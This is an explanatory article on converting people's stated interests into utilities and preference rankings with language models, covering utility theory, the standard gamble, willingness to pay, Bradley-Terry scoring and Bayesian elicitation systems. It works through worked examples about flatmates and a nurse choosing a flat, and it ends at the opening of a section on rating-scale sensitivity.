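# How reliably language models turn stated interests into utilities and preference rankings

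## Preferences, utilities and what reliability means

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants in a form that can be used to make a decision. People say in ordinary language what they want, what they would avoid and what they might trade away. Auctions, matching procedures and formal bargaining solutions require rankings or numbers, so these statements have to be converted. Researchers now often use large language models to do this. Whether the resulting numbers are reliable depends first on what they mean.

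Suppose Ana and Ben are moving into a shared house with three free rooms: a large quiet one at the back, a small one in the attic and a noisy one beside the kitchen. Ana writes that she works night shifts and sleeps until two in the afternoon, so quiet matters most to her, and that she could pay a little extra for it. Ben writes that a bad knee makes stairs painful, that noise hardly bothers him, and that he would love the space at the back for his keyboard. Both want the back room. A procedure for assigning the rooms needs a measure of how much Ana would lose by taking the attic room and how much Ben would lose by sleeping beside the kitchen, but neither of them has stated these losses as numbers.

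### What the numbers mean

Say that the following figures describe Ana correctly.

| | Back room | Attic | Kitchen room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Utility *u* | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 2*u* + 5 | 25 | 19 | 5 |
| *u*² | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| Highest monthly rent she would pay | $900 | $810 | $600 |
| Rent the landlord asks | $850 | $700 | $550 |
| Difference between the two | $50 | $110 | $50 |

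The ranking alone is an ordinal preference, which doesn't show how much better one room is than another. For a ranking to exist, Ana must be able to compare any two rooms, and her comparisons must not form a cycle. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Utility Engineering* that when both conditions hold, one can assign numbers that rise with preference, and any other numbers in the same order work equally well. So 10, 7, 0 and 100, 49, 0 express the same ordinal preference. Some procedures need only a ranking, such as one where people take turns, in a random order, picking their favourite from what is left.

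With a cardinal utility, the sizes of differences are meaningful too. On the scale 10, 7, 0, Ana loses 3 by moving from the back room to the attic and another 7 by moving from the attic to the kitchen room, so the second loss is more than twice the first. Squaring the numbers changes this ratio, because the steps become 51 and 49. A positive affine rescaling, which multiplies every number by the same positive factor and adds the same constant, preserves it. In the row 2*u* + 5, the steps are 6 and 14, still in the ratio 3 to 7. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but if one day warmed up more than another in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit. A score of 7 therefore means nothing without knowing what the ends of the scale stand for, and a room with a score of 10 is not "twice as good" as a room with a score of 5.

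The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used choices between lotteries to define what makes one difference in utility larger than another. Ana might be offered either the attic for certain or a coin toss between the back room and the kitchen room. If she takes the attic, the gap between attic and kitchen room must be larger for her than the gap between back room and attic. We can then raise the chance of the back room until she no longer cares which offer she gets. If that happens at 70 per cent, the attic sits 70 per cent of the way up her scale from the kitchen room to the back room. This position is the attic's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, a cardinal utility that gets its meaning from choices under risk. Asking for the probability outright is called the standard gamble.

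Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, compressed the theory into five assumptions about prospects, such as an even chance of a Buick or a Cadillac. A person can say which of two prospects is better or that they are equally good. The ordering is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A mixture of equally good prospects is as good as either of them. Between a better and a worse prospect there is always some mixture that exactly matches a middling one. And replacing a prospect by an equally good one inside a mixture changes nothing. From these assumptions follows a function *u* with

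*u*[*p*A + (1 − *p*)B] = *p* *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) *u*(B),

so the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. If *u* works, Nash notes, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. No other rescaling works, because every valid scale has to reproduce Ana's 70 per cent. The number 7 lies 70 per cent of the way from 0 to 10, and 19 lies 70 per cent of the way from 5 to 25, but 49 lies only 49 per cent of the way from 0 to 100. Someone who relied on the squared numbers would predict that Ana takes the coin toss, worth 50, over the attic, worth 49, and would be wrong.

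These utilities combine how much a person likes an option with how she feels about risk. If Ana dreads gambling over where she will sleep, her utility for the attic goes up, just as it would if she liked the attic more, and an observer cannot tell from the number alone which is the case.

Utility can also be measured in money. A person's willingness to pay for an item is the highest price at which she would still take it, and a quasi-linear utility is that value minus the price, *U*(*x*) − *p*. At the landlord's rents, Ana does best with the attic, which leaves her $110 a month ahead, compared with $50 for either of the other rooms. The attic's rent could rise by $60 before she would be indifferent between it and the back room. Subtracting prices fixes the unit, because doubling her three values without changing the rents would change her choice. The back room would then leave her $950 ahead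 and the attic $920. The zero point can still be chosen freely, and *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) fixes it by setting the utility of buying nothing to zero.

The convenience depends on the utility of money being close to linear over the amounts at stake. Nash accepted a good's money equivalent as an approximate utility under that condition. Ford and colleagues list what the quasi-linear model leaves out, including wealth effects and binding budgets. If Ana can afford at most $800 a month, her willingness to pay for the back room cannot exceed $800, however badly she needs the sleep.

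### Two people, two scales

Nothing so far lets us compare Ana's 7 with any of Ben's numbers. Ben's utilities might be 10 for the back room, 4 for the kitchen room and 0 for the attic. If Ana gets the back room and Ben the kitchen room, their utilities add up to 14. If Ben gets the back room and Ana the attic, the sum is 17, so a procedure that maximises the sum chooses this arrangement. Tripling Ana's numbers preserves her ranking, the relative sizes of the differences between her utilities and her choices between lotteries, but the sums become 34 and 31, and the back room goes to her. Nash treated each person's scale as separately arbitrary, and the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, chooses the same arrangement before and after the tripling.

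Adding utilities across people therefore requires an assumption from outside the theory. A common approach sets each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0. This treats the difference between Ana's best and worst rooms as equal to Ben's, even if Ana would be tolerably happy in any room and the attic would hurt Ben every day. Adding up willingness to pay instead assumes that a dollar matters equally to both, which favours whoever has more money.

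Economists have long disagreed about whether comparisons of utility between people can have a sound basis. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, grants that much of economics can do without them but argues that questions of equality and distribution cannot. His defence uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, but neither flatmate's paragraph contains anything that one could count in those units. Lionel Robbins, a sceptic, thought in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997) that his differences with his colleague Roy Harrod on the subject had very slight practical implications. Those differences matter for a procedure that adds two people's scores, because they can decide which flatmate gets the attic room.

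### How a model arrives at an answer

A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the model. Here it consists of an instruction, Ana's paragraph and a question about one or more rooms. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At the standard temperature, if "A" and "B" are the only options and A scores one point higher, the model picks A about 73 per cent of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this rule is exactly the conditional logit, a standard economic model of people who choose with some randomness. Because each reply is a random sample, researchers who want the model's typical answer repeat the call and average the results. Ford and colleagues, for example,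 made fifteen calls per question, each without any memory of the others.

Many models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much intermediate text the model writes before it gives its answer. This setting can change the answer, so a result for a model with reasoning off may not hold for the same model with reasoning on.

### Repeatability, self-consistency and fidelity

Repeatability means giving the same answer when asked the same question again, and language models do well on it. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans which of two written life stories they would prefer for themselves, then put the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2026. When people saw a pair again four weeks later, their two choices had a correlation of 0.49, meaning they picked the same story 74 per cent of the time. The model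 was much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.83 when it answered at once and 0.88 when it reasoned first, or roughly 92 and 94 per cent agreement.

A model that answers one question steadily may still give inconsistent answers to different questions. A model is self-consistent if a single utility function reproduces its average answers to different types of question. Ford and colleagues define this for two types. One asks for the highest price the user would pay for an item. The other presents two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. In the example of Ana's rooms, a model might put her willingness to pay at $900 for the back room and $810 for the attic. Those values imply that the attic's rent could rise by $60 before she became indifferent between the rooms. If the model answers $20 on every call,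 its answer is perfectly repeatable but $40 below what its own valuations imply.

In their notation each reply is a sum of three parts,

*Y* = *m*(*U*\*) + *δ* + *ε*,

where *m*(*U*\*) is the answer that the best-fitting utility function implies, *δ* is a discrepancy that persists from call to call, and *ε* is sampling noise that averages out to zero. Fifteen calls cut the typical size of the averaged noise to about a quarter. They do nothing to *δ*, and a self-consistent model is one for which *δ* is zero on every question.

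Fidelity is agreement between the model's estimate and the preferences of the person or population it should represent. A model can lack it entirely while having the other two properties. Suppose a model ignores Ana's paragraph and returns local market values on every call, with $900 for the back room, $800 for the kitchen room and $650 for the attic. Its answers about rent changes match these values to the dollar. At the landlord's rents, this model would place Ana in the kitchen room, with an apparent surplus of $250 a month, although she ranks that room last and her own figures favour the attic. For Ben, the same numbers happen to give the right ranking. Repeating or cross-checking the questions would not expose the fault, because the model's answers are consistent but don't depend on anything Ana wrote. Ford and colleagues state that their audit cannot detect this kind of error because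 they used no human data.

If Ana's preferences fit one quasi-linear utility and the model's answers do not, the model must be misjudging her on at least one type of question. But people's preferences may not fit one utility either, which makes fidelity harder to measure. If someone reverses a quarter of her own choices after four weeks, even a perfect proxy (a model answering on her behalf) would often appear to be wrong.

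Rankings that people write down also have defects. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) had 781 paid online participants, recruited through Prolific, rank 50 tasks by preference, starting from a random order. Fully sorting such a list takes about 39 moves on average, but the submitted lists were only about 19 moves from their starting order. Participants had mostly arranged their favourites at the top and left the middle as they found it, so some of the disagreement between a model's ranking and a person's list comes from positions the person never thought about.

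### Three jobs for a model

Researchers ask language models for preferences in three quite different roles, and the word "reliable" changes its meaning with each.

One job is interpreting a particular person's words. Rusak and colleagues give the example of somebody who loves crisp textures and tart flavours but avoids fruit with pits. From that sentence a model can assign 1 to an apple, 0.4 to a banana and 0 to a cherry, and if a date is added later, it can rank it below the cherry without asking more questions. Their experiment turned Prolific workers' own descriptions of the tasks they liked and disliked into von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities between 0 and 1. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people describe in their own words how they choose between lotteries, an AI agent predicts their choices from the description, and the experimenters compare the predictions with their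 actual choices. Ana and Ben need a model to do this job, as does anyone who wants to use stated interests in an auction or a negotiation, and the reliability of elicited utilities depends mainly on how well the model does it.

A model can also stand in for a population. Abdel Haq and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to predict the preference of a typical American, and their results are encouraging for that purpose. The model's choice had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.36 with the choice of a random respondent, compared with only 0.22 between two respondents' choices. They also estimate that, once noise is removed, an average of 20 per cent of people truly prefer the life story that the majority rejects. A model that always identified the majority's preference would therefore still be wrong about one person in five on average, and those people have the most to gain from describing themselves. Giving the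 model each respondent's age, gender, family situation and answers to an eight-item attitude questionnaire brought no meaningful improvement. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish the preferences of specific individuals. A paragraph in someone's own words may be more informative than a questionnaire, but that would need to be tested separately.

In the remaining role, the model reports its own choices. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed models two at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order swapped and fitted a utility to the answers. The fit was good, and better for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) likewise found that fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices held back from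 the fitting, averaged over seven models and four subjects. However, Ajayi and Chowdhury (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the options systematically and found significant incoherence even in the most capable models, though less when the models had time to reason.

This dispute matters for Ana because a model whose choices shift with the order or phrasing of options when it answers for itself is likely to have the same weakness when it answers for her, since the mechanism is the same. Good results on the model's own choices are weaker evidence about how well it will answer for her. Those choices don't represent a person, so they can't show whether the model represents one faithfully. Success at predicting which of two options a model picks is also mostly evidence about a ranking, and Ford and colleagues point out that a perfectly transitive ordering does not guarantee coherent dollar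 amounts. A model could rank 500 outcomes without contradiction and still put the wrong price on a quiet room for someone who works nights.

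## Methods for turning a person's words into numbers

Leila, an imaginary nurse, is looking for a flat. She writes: "I cycle to the hospital for early shifts, so a short ride matters most. I study in the evenings and would love a second room for a desk. A balcony would be nice, but I can live without one." Three flats are available. The canal flat is a ten-minute ride from the hospital and has one room and a balcony. The mill flat is a twenty-five-minute ride away and has two rooms but no balcony. The tower flat is a forty-minute ride away and has one room and a balcony.

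Suppose a language model reads her message and answers five kinds of question on her behalf, with the following invented results.

| Method | Canal | Mill | Tower | Mill's place between tower (0) and canal (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating out of 100 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Highest monthly rent | $1,200 | $1,100 | $800 | 0.75 |
| Standard gamble | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Weighted features | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
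| Pairwise choices | 3.30 | 2.20 | 0 | 0.67 |

The ranking is the same in all five rows, but the mill flat's position varies from 0.67 to 0.85 of the way up. None of these answers has to be a mistake, because the questions measure different things and rest on different assumptions. People answered such questions long before language models existed, and much of the evidence comparing the methods comes from medicine, where researchers use the methods to value states of health.

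### Direct rating

The simplest way to prompt a model is to ask it to score, from 0 to 100, how much the user would like the mill flat. Wang, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, compared rating with two other methods among forty women who were considering or undergoing breast reconstruction. Each woman took four minutes on average to rank nine cards describing possible results, and about three minutes to rate them by placing them on a line from 0 to 100. The ratings also showed how strongly she preferred one result to another, which the ranking didn't.

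The gaps between ratings are meaningful only if the rater uses the scale evenly. If Leila does, her step from 20 to 70 is an improvement two and a half times as large as her step from 70 to 90. Such ratings are a cardinal utility for outcomes that are certain. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, call what these ratings measure strength of preference. They point out that it rests on introspection, which nobody can verify by watching what a person chooses. Leila, for example, would pick the canal flat over the mill flat whether she rated them 90 and 70 or 90 and 89.

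The study by Wang and colleagues shows how much ratings depend on the ends of the scale. The women put their favourite card at 100 and their least favourite at 0 without prompting. When the interviewer added a card for death, most of them bunched their ratings near 100, and the median for a poor result with an implant rose from 27.5 to 100. It rose because the bottom of the scale had moved, not because the result looked any better. When a model scores one flat per call, it has no best or worst option for comparison, so a score of 70 is hard to interpret unless the prompt describes both ends.

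### Willingness to pay

Ford and colleagues ask a model for a user's willingness to pay without telling it the listed price. The answers form a quasi-linear utility in dollars. On Leila's figures, the canal flat is worth $100 a month more to her than the mill flat, and subtracting each flat's actual rent from its value shows which one leaves her best off.

This assumes that her budget does not bind and that money and flats are separate sources of value. Dyer and Sarin show that a difference in willingness to pay measures strength of preference only if an extra dollar is worth the same to her whichever flat she has. Its worth could easily differ between the flats. For example, if living in the tower flat meant paying for a bus pass every winter, a dollar might matter more to her there than in the canal flat.

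Leila's message also contains no amounts. A model that answers $1,200 must be drawing on what it has learned about rents and about people like her, so her words can at most adjust an estimate based on that knowledge. Researchers can also infer values from a model's choices instead of asking it for a dollar amount. Ford and colleagues describe work by Reusens and co-authors, who varied the prices of hotel rooms, recorded which of two rooms a model picked, and calculated from these choices what each attribute of a room was worth. This method takes many more queries and a statistical model of choice.

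### The standard gamble

For Leila, the standard gamble asks what chance of the canal flat, with the tower flat otherwise, would be as good as having the mill flat for certain. If the answer is 85 per cent, then

*u*(mill) = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

*A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the standard gamble as the choice-based method for valuing health with the strongest theoretical background, because it follows from expected utility theory. The method yields a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. Rusak and colleagues used the standard gamble in their matching experiment.

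People find it hard to name such a probability outright, so Wang and colleagues approached it in steps. The interviewer might offer a choice between a good reconstruction for certain and a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of an excellent one and a 5 per cent chance of a poor one. If the woman took the gamble, the interviewer changed the odds to 90 and 10 per cent, and so on until she preferred the certain result. This took twelve minutes on average, and nine of the women had questions or concerns about the process or its length. A program can put the same series of choices to a model with little time or effort.

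A second gamble can also extend the scale to a worse outcome. Wang and colleagues first used each woman's best and worst results as the prizes, then ran another gamble to place her worst result between death and her best one. If the first gamble gives a result a utility of *P* and the second gives her worst result a utility of *Q*, the first result's utility on the longer scale is *P* + (1 − *P*)*Q*. Suppose Leila will sleep on a friend's sofa if she finds nothing, and the tower flat is as good to her as a 40 per cent chance of the canal flat and a 60 per cent chance of the sofa. The mill flat, worth 0.85 on the original scale, is then worth 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.91 on the scale from sofa to canal flat. Bargaining solutions need this longer scale because they use each party's gain over what it would get without an agreement.

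### Why a rating and a gamble can differ

Leila's mill flat scores 0.71 by rating and 0.85 by gamble. Medical researchers also often find that ratings are lower than gamble scores. *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy*, which valued the results of two kinds of thyroid surgery, found this in every scenario using the standard gamble. *Cost effectiveness of outpatient treatment for febrile neutropaenia in adult cancer patients* notes that ratings do not usually count as utilities, because people give them under certainty. It converts a rating *v* with the formula 1 − (1 − *v*)^1.61. This formula would turn Leila's 0.71 into 0.87, close to her gamble score, though an exponent that comes from health states may not suit flats.

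Dyer and Sarin explain the gap with an example about oranges. Suppose someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. Economists would call this person risk averse, because the lottery offers four oranges on average. But if going from none to three is as much of an improvement to them as going from three to eight, then three oranges are halfway up their scale. An even chance of eight or none is also worth half, so their indifference has nothing to do with risk. Dyer and Sarin call a person relatively risk averse only if they want better odds than their strength of preference would justify. Leila is relatively risk averse, because she rates the mill flat 71 per cent of the way up her scale but wants an 85 per cent chance of the canal flat before she will gamble. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because only the gamble includes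 her attitude to risk.

Dyer and Sarin cite John Harsanyi, who argued that preferences between lotteries should depend only on strength of preference for the outcomes, and Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn, who disagreed. In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) measured each person's utility for money in four ways, one by introspection and three through choices. When they assumed expected utility, the method that used lotteries with a two-thirds chance of the better prize disagreed with the other three. All four agreed when they instead used prospect theory, in which people can weight probabilities unevenly, so that a stated chance *p* affects a choice as if it were *w*(*p*).

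On this account, a standard gamble gives *u* = *w*(*p*) rather than *u* = *p*. If Leila treats an 85 per cent chance as though it were 71 per cent, her rating and her gamble imply the same utility, and 0.85 overstates it. If she instead dislikes risking a forty-minute ride, 0.85 is her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and the right input for a procedure that relies on expected utility. Her message doesn't mention risk, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. A model's answer of "85 per cent" therefore depends on a guess about her attitude to risk as well as her taste in flats.

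### Feature weights

Another approach is to score each feature, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the ride scores 1 at ten minutes, 0.5 at twenty-five and 0 at forty, and a second room and a balcony each score 1 if the flat has one. With weights of 0.6 for the ride, 0.3 for the room and 0.1 for the balcony, the canal flat scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, the mill flat 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the tower flat 0.1. The big advantage is that the same weights apply to any new flat, without asking the person anything else.

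The weights only have meaning together with the ranges. A weight of 0.6 against 0.3 means that cutting the ride from forty minutes to ten is worth twice as much to Leila as a second room. If every flat in town were between ten and twelve minutes away, the ride could still be what "matters most" to her, but it should get almost no weight. A model that set the weights from her wording alone would give the ride too much weight.

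Adding up also assumes that the value of each feature doesn't depend on the others. Leila may value a desk much less if a long ride brings her home exhausted. If she cannot reach an early shift from more than half an hour away, the system needs a hard limit, because no weight expresses that properly. If the assumptions hold and the weights reflect her real trade-offs, the total is, like a rating, a cardinal utility for outcomes that are certain, but it doesn't measure her attitude to lotteries.

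Even then, the sizes of the weights are hard to infer from a text. If the weights are changed to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the canal flat scores 0.6 and the mill flat scores 0.65. Both sets of weights are consistent with everything Leila wrote, with the ride first, the room next and the balcony last, but they result in different choices of flat.

### Pairwise choices and the Bradley-Terry model

One can also show a language model two flats and ask in repeated calls which one Leila would prefer, instead of asking for numbers. Say the model picks the canal flat over the mill flat in 15 of 20 calls, and the mill flat over the tower flat in 18 of 20. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these counts into utilities.

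Give every option a positive strength *s*, and suppose that A's chance of winning against B is its share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B).

B's chance is *s*_B / (*s*_A + *s*_B). Dividing A's chance by B's gives the odds, which are *s*_A / *s*_B. Now write each strength as *s* = e^*u*, where *u* is the option's utility. The odds become e^(*u*_A − *u*_B), and taking the logarithm of both sides leaves

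ln[P / (1 − P)] = *u*_A − *u*_B,

where P is the chance of choosing A. So the log odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in utility. Three wins in four are odds of 3 to 1, and ln 3 is about 1.10, so the canal flat stands 1.10 above the mill flat. Nine wins in ten give ln 9, about 2.20, between the mill flat and the tower flat. With the tower flat at 0, the mill flat is at 2.20 and the canal flat at 3.30, and the model predicts that the canal flat beats the tower flat with odds of 27 to 1.

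The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) settles on one set of scores by making them add up to zero, which for Leila gives 1.47, 0.37 and −1.83. The unit comes from the randomness of the answers, so a difference of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The scores are therefore cardinal only if the Bradley-Terry model describes that randomness correctly, and they are neither dollars nor von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

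The method infers the strength of a preference from how often the answers vary, so it can't measure strength when they never do. The inference is reasonable for a person who wavers between two flats because they are almost equally good. But if the model picks the canal flat over the mill flat in all 20 calls, no finite difference in utility fits best, because a larger difference always makes 20 straight wins more probable. The answers show only which flat the model prefers. An analyst can force a finite estimate, for instance by adding half a win to each side, which gives ln 41, or 3.7. After 200 identical answers, the same adjustment gives ln 401, or 6.0, so the estimate grows by more than half just because the question was asked more often.

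The scores can be finite even if one option always wins in some pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Lester Ford Jr. with establishing in 1957 when the data identify the scores. They stay finite unless some group of options wins every comparison with the rest. For example, at equal rents, a sensible chooser would never take the tower flat over the canal flat, because the tower flat has the same features and a longer ride. The gap between their scores is still finite if the canal flat sometimes loses to the mill flat and the mill flat sometimes loses to the tower flat.

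Small errors can change the estimates a lot even when the answers still vary a little. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which A beats C 99 per cent of the time and B beats C 98 per cent of the time. Two fitted models both reproduce the 98 per cent figure, but one puts A's chance of beating C at 99.99 per cent and the other at 98.01 per cent. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model gives A a 99.5 per cent chance of beating B, and the second gives it 50.1 per cent. Language models often answer nearly this consistently, as GPT-5.4 did when choosing between life stories.

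The amount of variation in a language model's choices also depends on its temperature setting. If the model answers with a single token, halving the temperature turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1 and doubles the apparent gap between the flats from 1.10 to 2.20, even though Leila's preferences have not changed. A consistent choice can reflect a weak preference. Anyone would pick the cheaper of two identical flats every time, even if the rents were only $5 apart.

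A better way to measure intensity in a model that always gives the same answer is to vary the options. If the canal flat's rent rises by $10 at a time, the model will at some point switch to the mill flat. If it switches when the canal flat costs $100 more, the difference is about $100. The standard gamble varies a probability instead of the rent. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) allows for error in the answers by assuming that a person choosing between lotteries compares their expected utilities plus a random error. It covers only utility curves that keep rising, flatten out as outcomes improve and have no very steep stretches. The probabilities in the lotteries fix the relative sizes of the differences in utility, so the unit doesn't come from the noise alone.

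### Bayesian elicitation

Bayesian elicitation keeps a probability distribution over the person's possible utilities and narrows it with each answer. The distribution shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a single score does not.

Suppose, for example, that only two descriptions of Leila are possible. In one, her weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the canal flat suits her best. In the other, her weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the mill flat suits her best. Her message fits both equally well, so each has a probability of 50 per cent before she gives any further answer. These starting probabilities are called the prior.

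The next step is to choose a question. Asking whether she would like a balcony is pointless, because she would give the same answer under both descriptions. Asking whether she would give up the balcony and cycle fifteen minutes further for a separate study is much better. If she would say yes with a probability of 20 per cent under the first description and 80 per cent under the second, either answer would raise the probability of one description from 50 to 80 per cent. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, would fall from 1 bit to 0.72, so the expected information gain is 0.28 bits, compared with zero for the first question.

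Leila replies, "Probably, if I could leave the desk set up." A language model must now estimate how likely such a reply would be under each description. If it is three times as likely under the second, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by three, which raises the probability of the second description to 75 per cent. Averaging the two sets of scores with these probabilities gives 0.625 for the canal flat and 0.638 for the mill flat. The mill flat is now ahead, but the gap is so small that another question is worthwhile.

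Real systems use many more candidate utilities, and they differ in what their questions are meant to reveal. *VISTA* (2026) picks the question that should reveal most about the answers it needs to predict, rather than about the person's preferences in general. It stops once the best remaining question offers only a small fraction of the information the first one did. For Leila, it would skip questions about details that cannot change which flat she should take.

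Bayesian elicitation assigns probabilities to candidate utilities of an existing kind. If the candidates are feature weights, the result is an uncertain weighted score, with all the assumptions of adding up features. The method also assumes that the true utility is among the candidates and that the likelihood of each answer under each candidate is known. The Bradley-Terry formula can supply that likelihood for a yes or no between two flats. There is no established formula for a sentence like Leila's, so the model's interpretation determines how much the candidates' probabilities change.

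An early system of this kind was PEBOL, which Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, built with models that are now long outdated. PEBOL gives each item a utility between 0 (complete dislike) and 1 (complete like). Its prior is a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats every value in that range as equally likely. In each turn it picks an item that is promising, uncertain or both, and a language model extracts a short feature from the item's description and asks about it, for example whether the user is interested in films with patriotic themes. The user answers yes or no. A separate model then estimates, for every item, the probability *w* that its description implies the stated preference, and PEBOL updates

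α → α + *w*,  β → β + (1 − *w*).

The expected utility is α / (α + β).

Suppose PEBOL asks Leila whether she wants a study, she says yes, and *w* is 0.9 for the mill flat and 0.2 for the canal flat. It then asks whether she wants a short ride, she again says yes, and *w* is 0.5 for the mill flat and 0.9 for the canal flat. The mill flat ends with α = 2.4 and β = 1.6, an expected utility of 0.60, and the canal flat with α = 2.1 and β = 1.9, an expected utility of 0.53. The mill flat ranks higher even though the ride matters most to Leila, because the rule gives every answer the same weight. PEBOL's "utility" is therefore closer to the share of her stated wishes that a flat satisfies.

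Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on simulated users, each of whom liked one item out of 100. Each user's score was 1 divided by the item's place in a list of ten recommendations, or zero if the item was missing, and the scores were averaged. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL scored 0.27, compared with 0.12 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Gemini Pro when each ran the whole conversation alone. On recipes it barely beat Gemini Pro, 0.17 to 0.16. Much of the advantage came from not repeating questions. When the prompt no longer listed the features already covered, the restaurant score fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

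### Starting from an interview

PEBOL starts every conversation with no information about the user's preferences. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) uses a language model to give a housing search a better starting point. The model plays an estate agent and asks at most five questions. It then returns limits, such as a minimum size and a maximum price, and either a weight for each feature or just a ranking of the features by importance.

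This method turns the ranking into weights by drawing each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the feature's rank. The variance is also larger for features that vary more across the listings. If Leila's three features varied equally, the standard deviations of their weights would be 1 for the ride, 0.71 for the room and 0.58 for the balcony. This reading of her words is deliberately vague. Because the mean is zero, the ranking affects how large a weight is likely to be but not its sign, so a draw could reward longer rides.

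The program applies these weights to five random pairs of homes and treats the resulting choices as if the user had made them. It fits a flexible utility curve to these choices, then asks the user to compare up to 25 real pairs and updates the curve after each one. It models the choices with a close relative of Bradley-Terry that assumes normally distributed noise, so it yields the same kind of utility. The program first compresses twelve features of a home into six numbers so that it can learn from so few answers.

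Eichelbeck and colleagues tested the system on property listings from Madrid, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite playing four types of home-seeker, such as a student on a tight budget. The model received a written description of the person instead of a live interview, so the test covers turning a paragraph like Leila's into a set of weights. They measured how often the final utilities ranked two homes correctly, where guessing would score about 0.5.

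| Starting point | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Weights stated directly by the model | 0.488 ± 0.024 |
| Weights drawn from the model's ranking | 0.613 ± 0.024 |
| One fixed set of weights for everybody | 0.605 ± 0.024 |

Asking the model for exact weights left the system no better than guessing, even after 25 comparisons. Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since the weights were precise but wrong and the later answers never made up for the error. Starting from a ranking avoided this problem, but it did not clearly beat a fixed guess that used no information about the person. They suspect that the fixed weights did well because nearly every simulated person wanted a low price, which would not hold for a wider population. The result also depends on the model. When they repeated the test with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the three starting points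 scored 0.558, 0.573 and 0.565, too close to separate. The evidence for asking models for rankings instead of weights is therefore suggestive, and all of it comes from simulated people.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), a newer system that helps investors choose a portfolio, keeps explicit weights but lets free text adjust them gradually. It maintains 200 candidate sets of weights on dimensions such as risk tolerance. When a client writes something like "I love volatility", a language model scores how strongly the statement bears on each dimension and in which direction, and candidates that fit the statement gain probability. A cap on each update keeps any single statement from deciding the weights. Unlike in PEBOL, a statement can make one dimension count for more than another. Answers to pairwise questions update the same probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula,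 and the system asks whichever question should most reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. It stores firm requirements separately as rules.

Tiwari and colleagues measured regret, the difference in utility between the best of 75 portfolios and the one the system recommended. Their system's average regret was 0.28 after one question and 0.04 after five. After one question, PEBOL's was 0.65 and that of OPEN, a 2024 system that asks only pairwise questions, was 0.68. Part of this lead may come from the language model, since their system ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other two on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. But versions of their system without the prior from survey data, or without the opening phase that looks for relevant dimensions, started with regret above 0.44, so the design matters too. For two of the five types of client, a version limited to pairwise choices had lower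 regret than the full system after fifteen turns, because late questions of other kinds disturbed estimates that were already good.

This test also used simulated clients, played by Claude Sonnet 5, each with a hidden utility that was linear in a portfolio's features. The system assumes a linear utility too, so the low regret shows that it can recover the weights when a client's utility is linear. A person like Leila, who might want the second room only if the ride stays short, would be a harder case.

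## Sensitivity to rating scales and units

The model rated Leila's three flats 90, 70 and 20 out of 100. A developer could instead have asked for whole numbers from 1 to 3, or for anything between −5 and +5. Leila's wishes don't depend on the scale, so her scores should express the same preferences whichever one is used. Scale sensitivity is the change in a model's scores that comes only from the design of the rating scale. Some of these changes are harmless, but others alter the preferences that the scores express.

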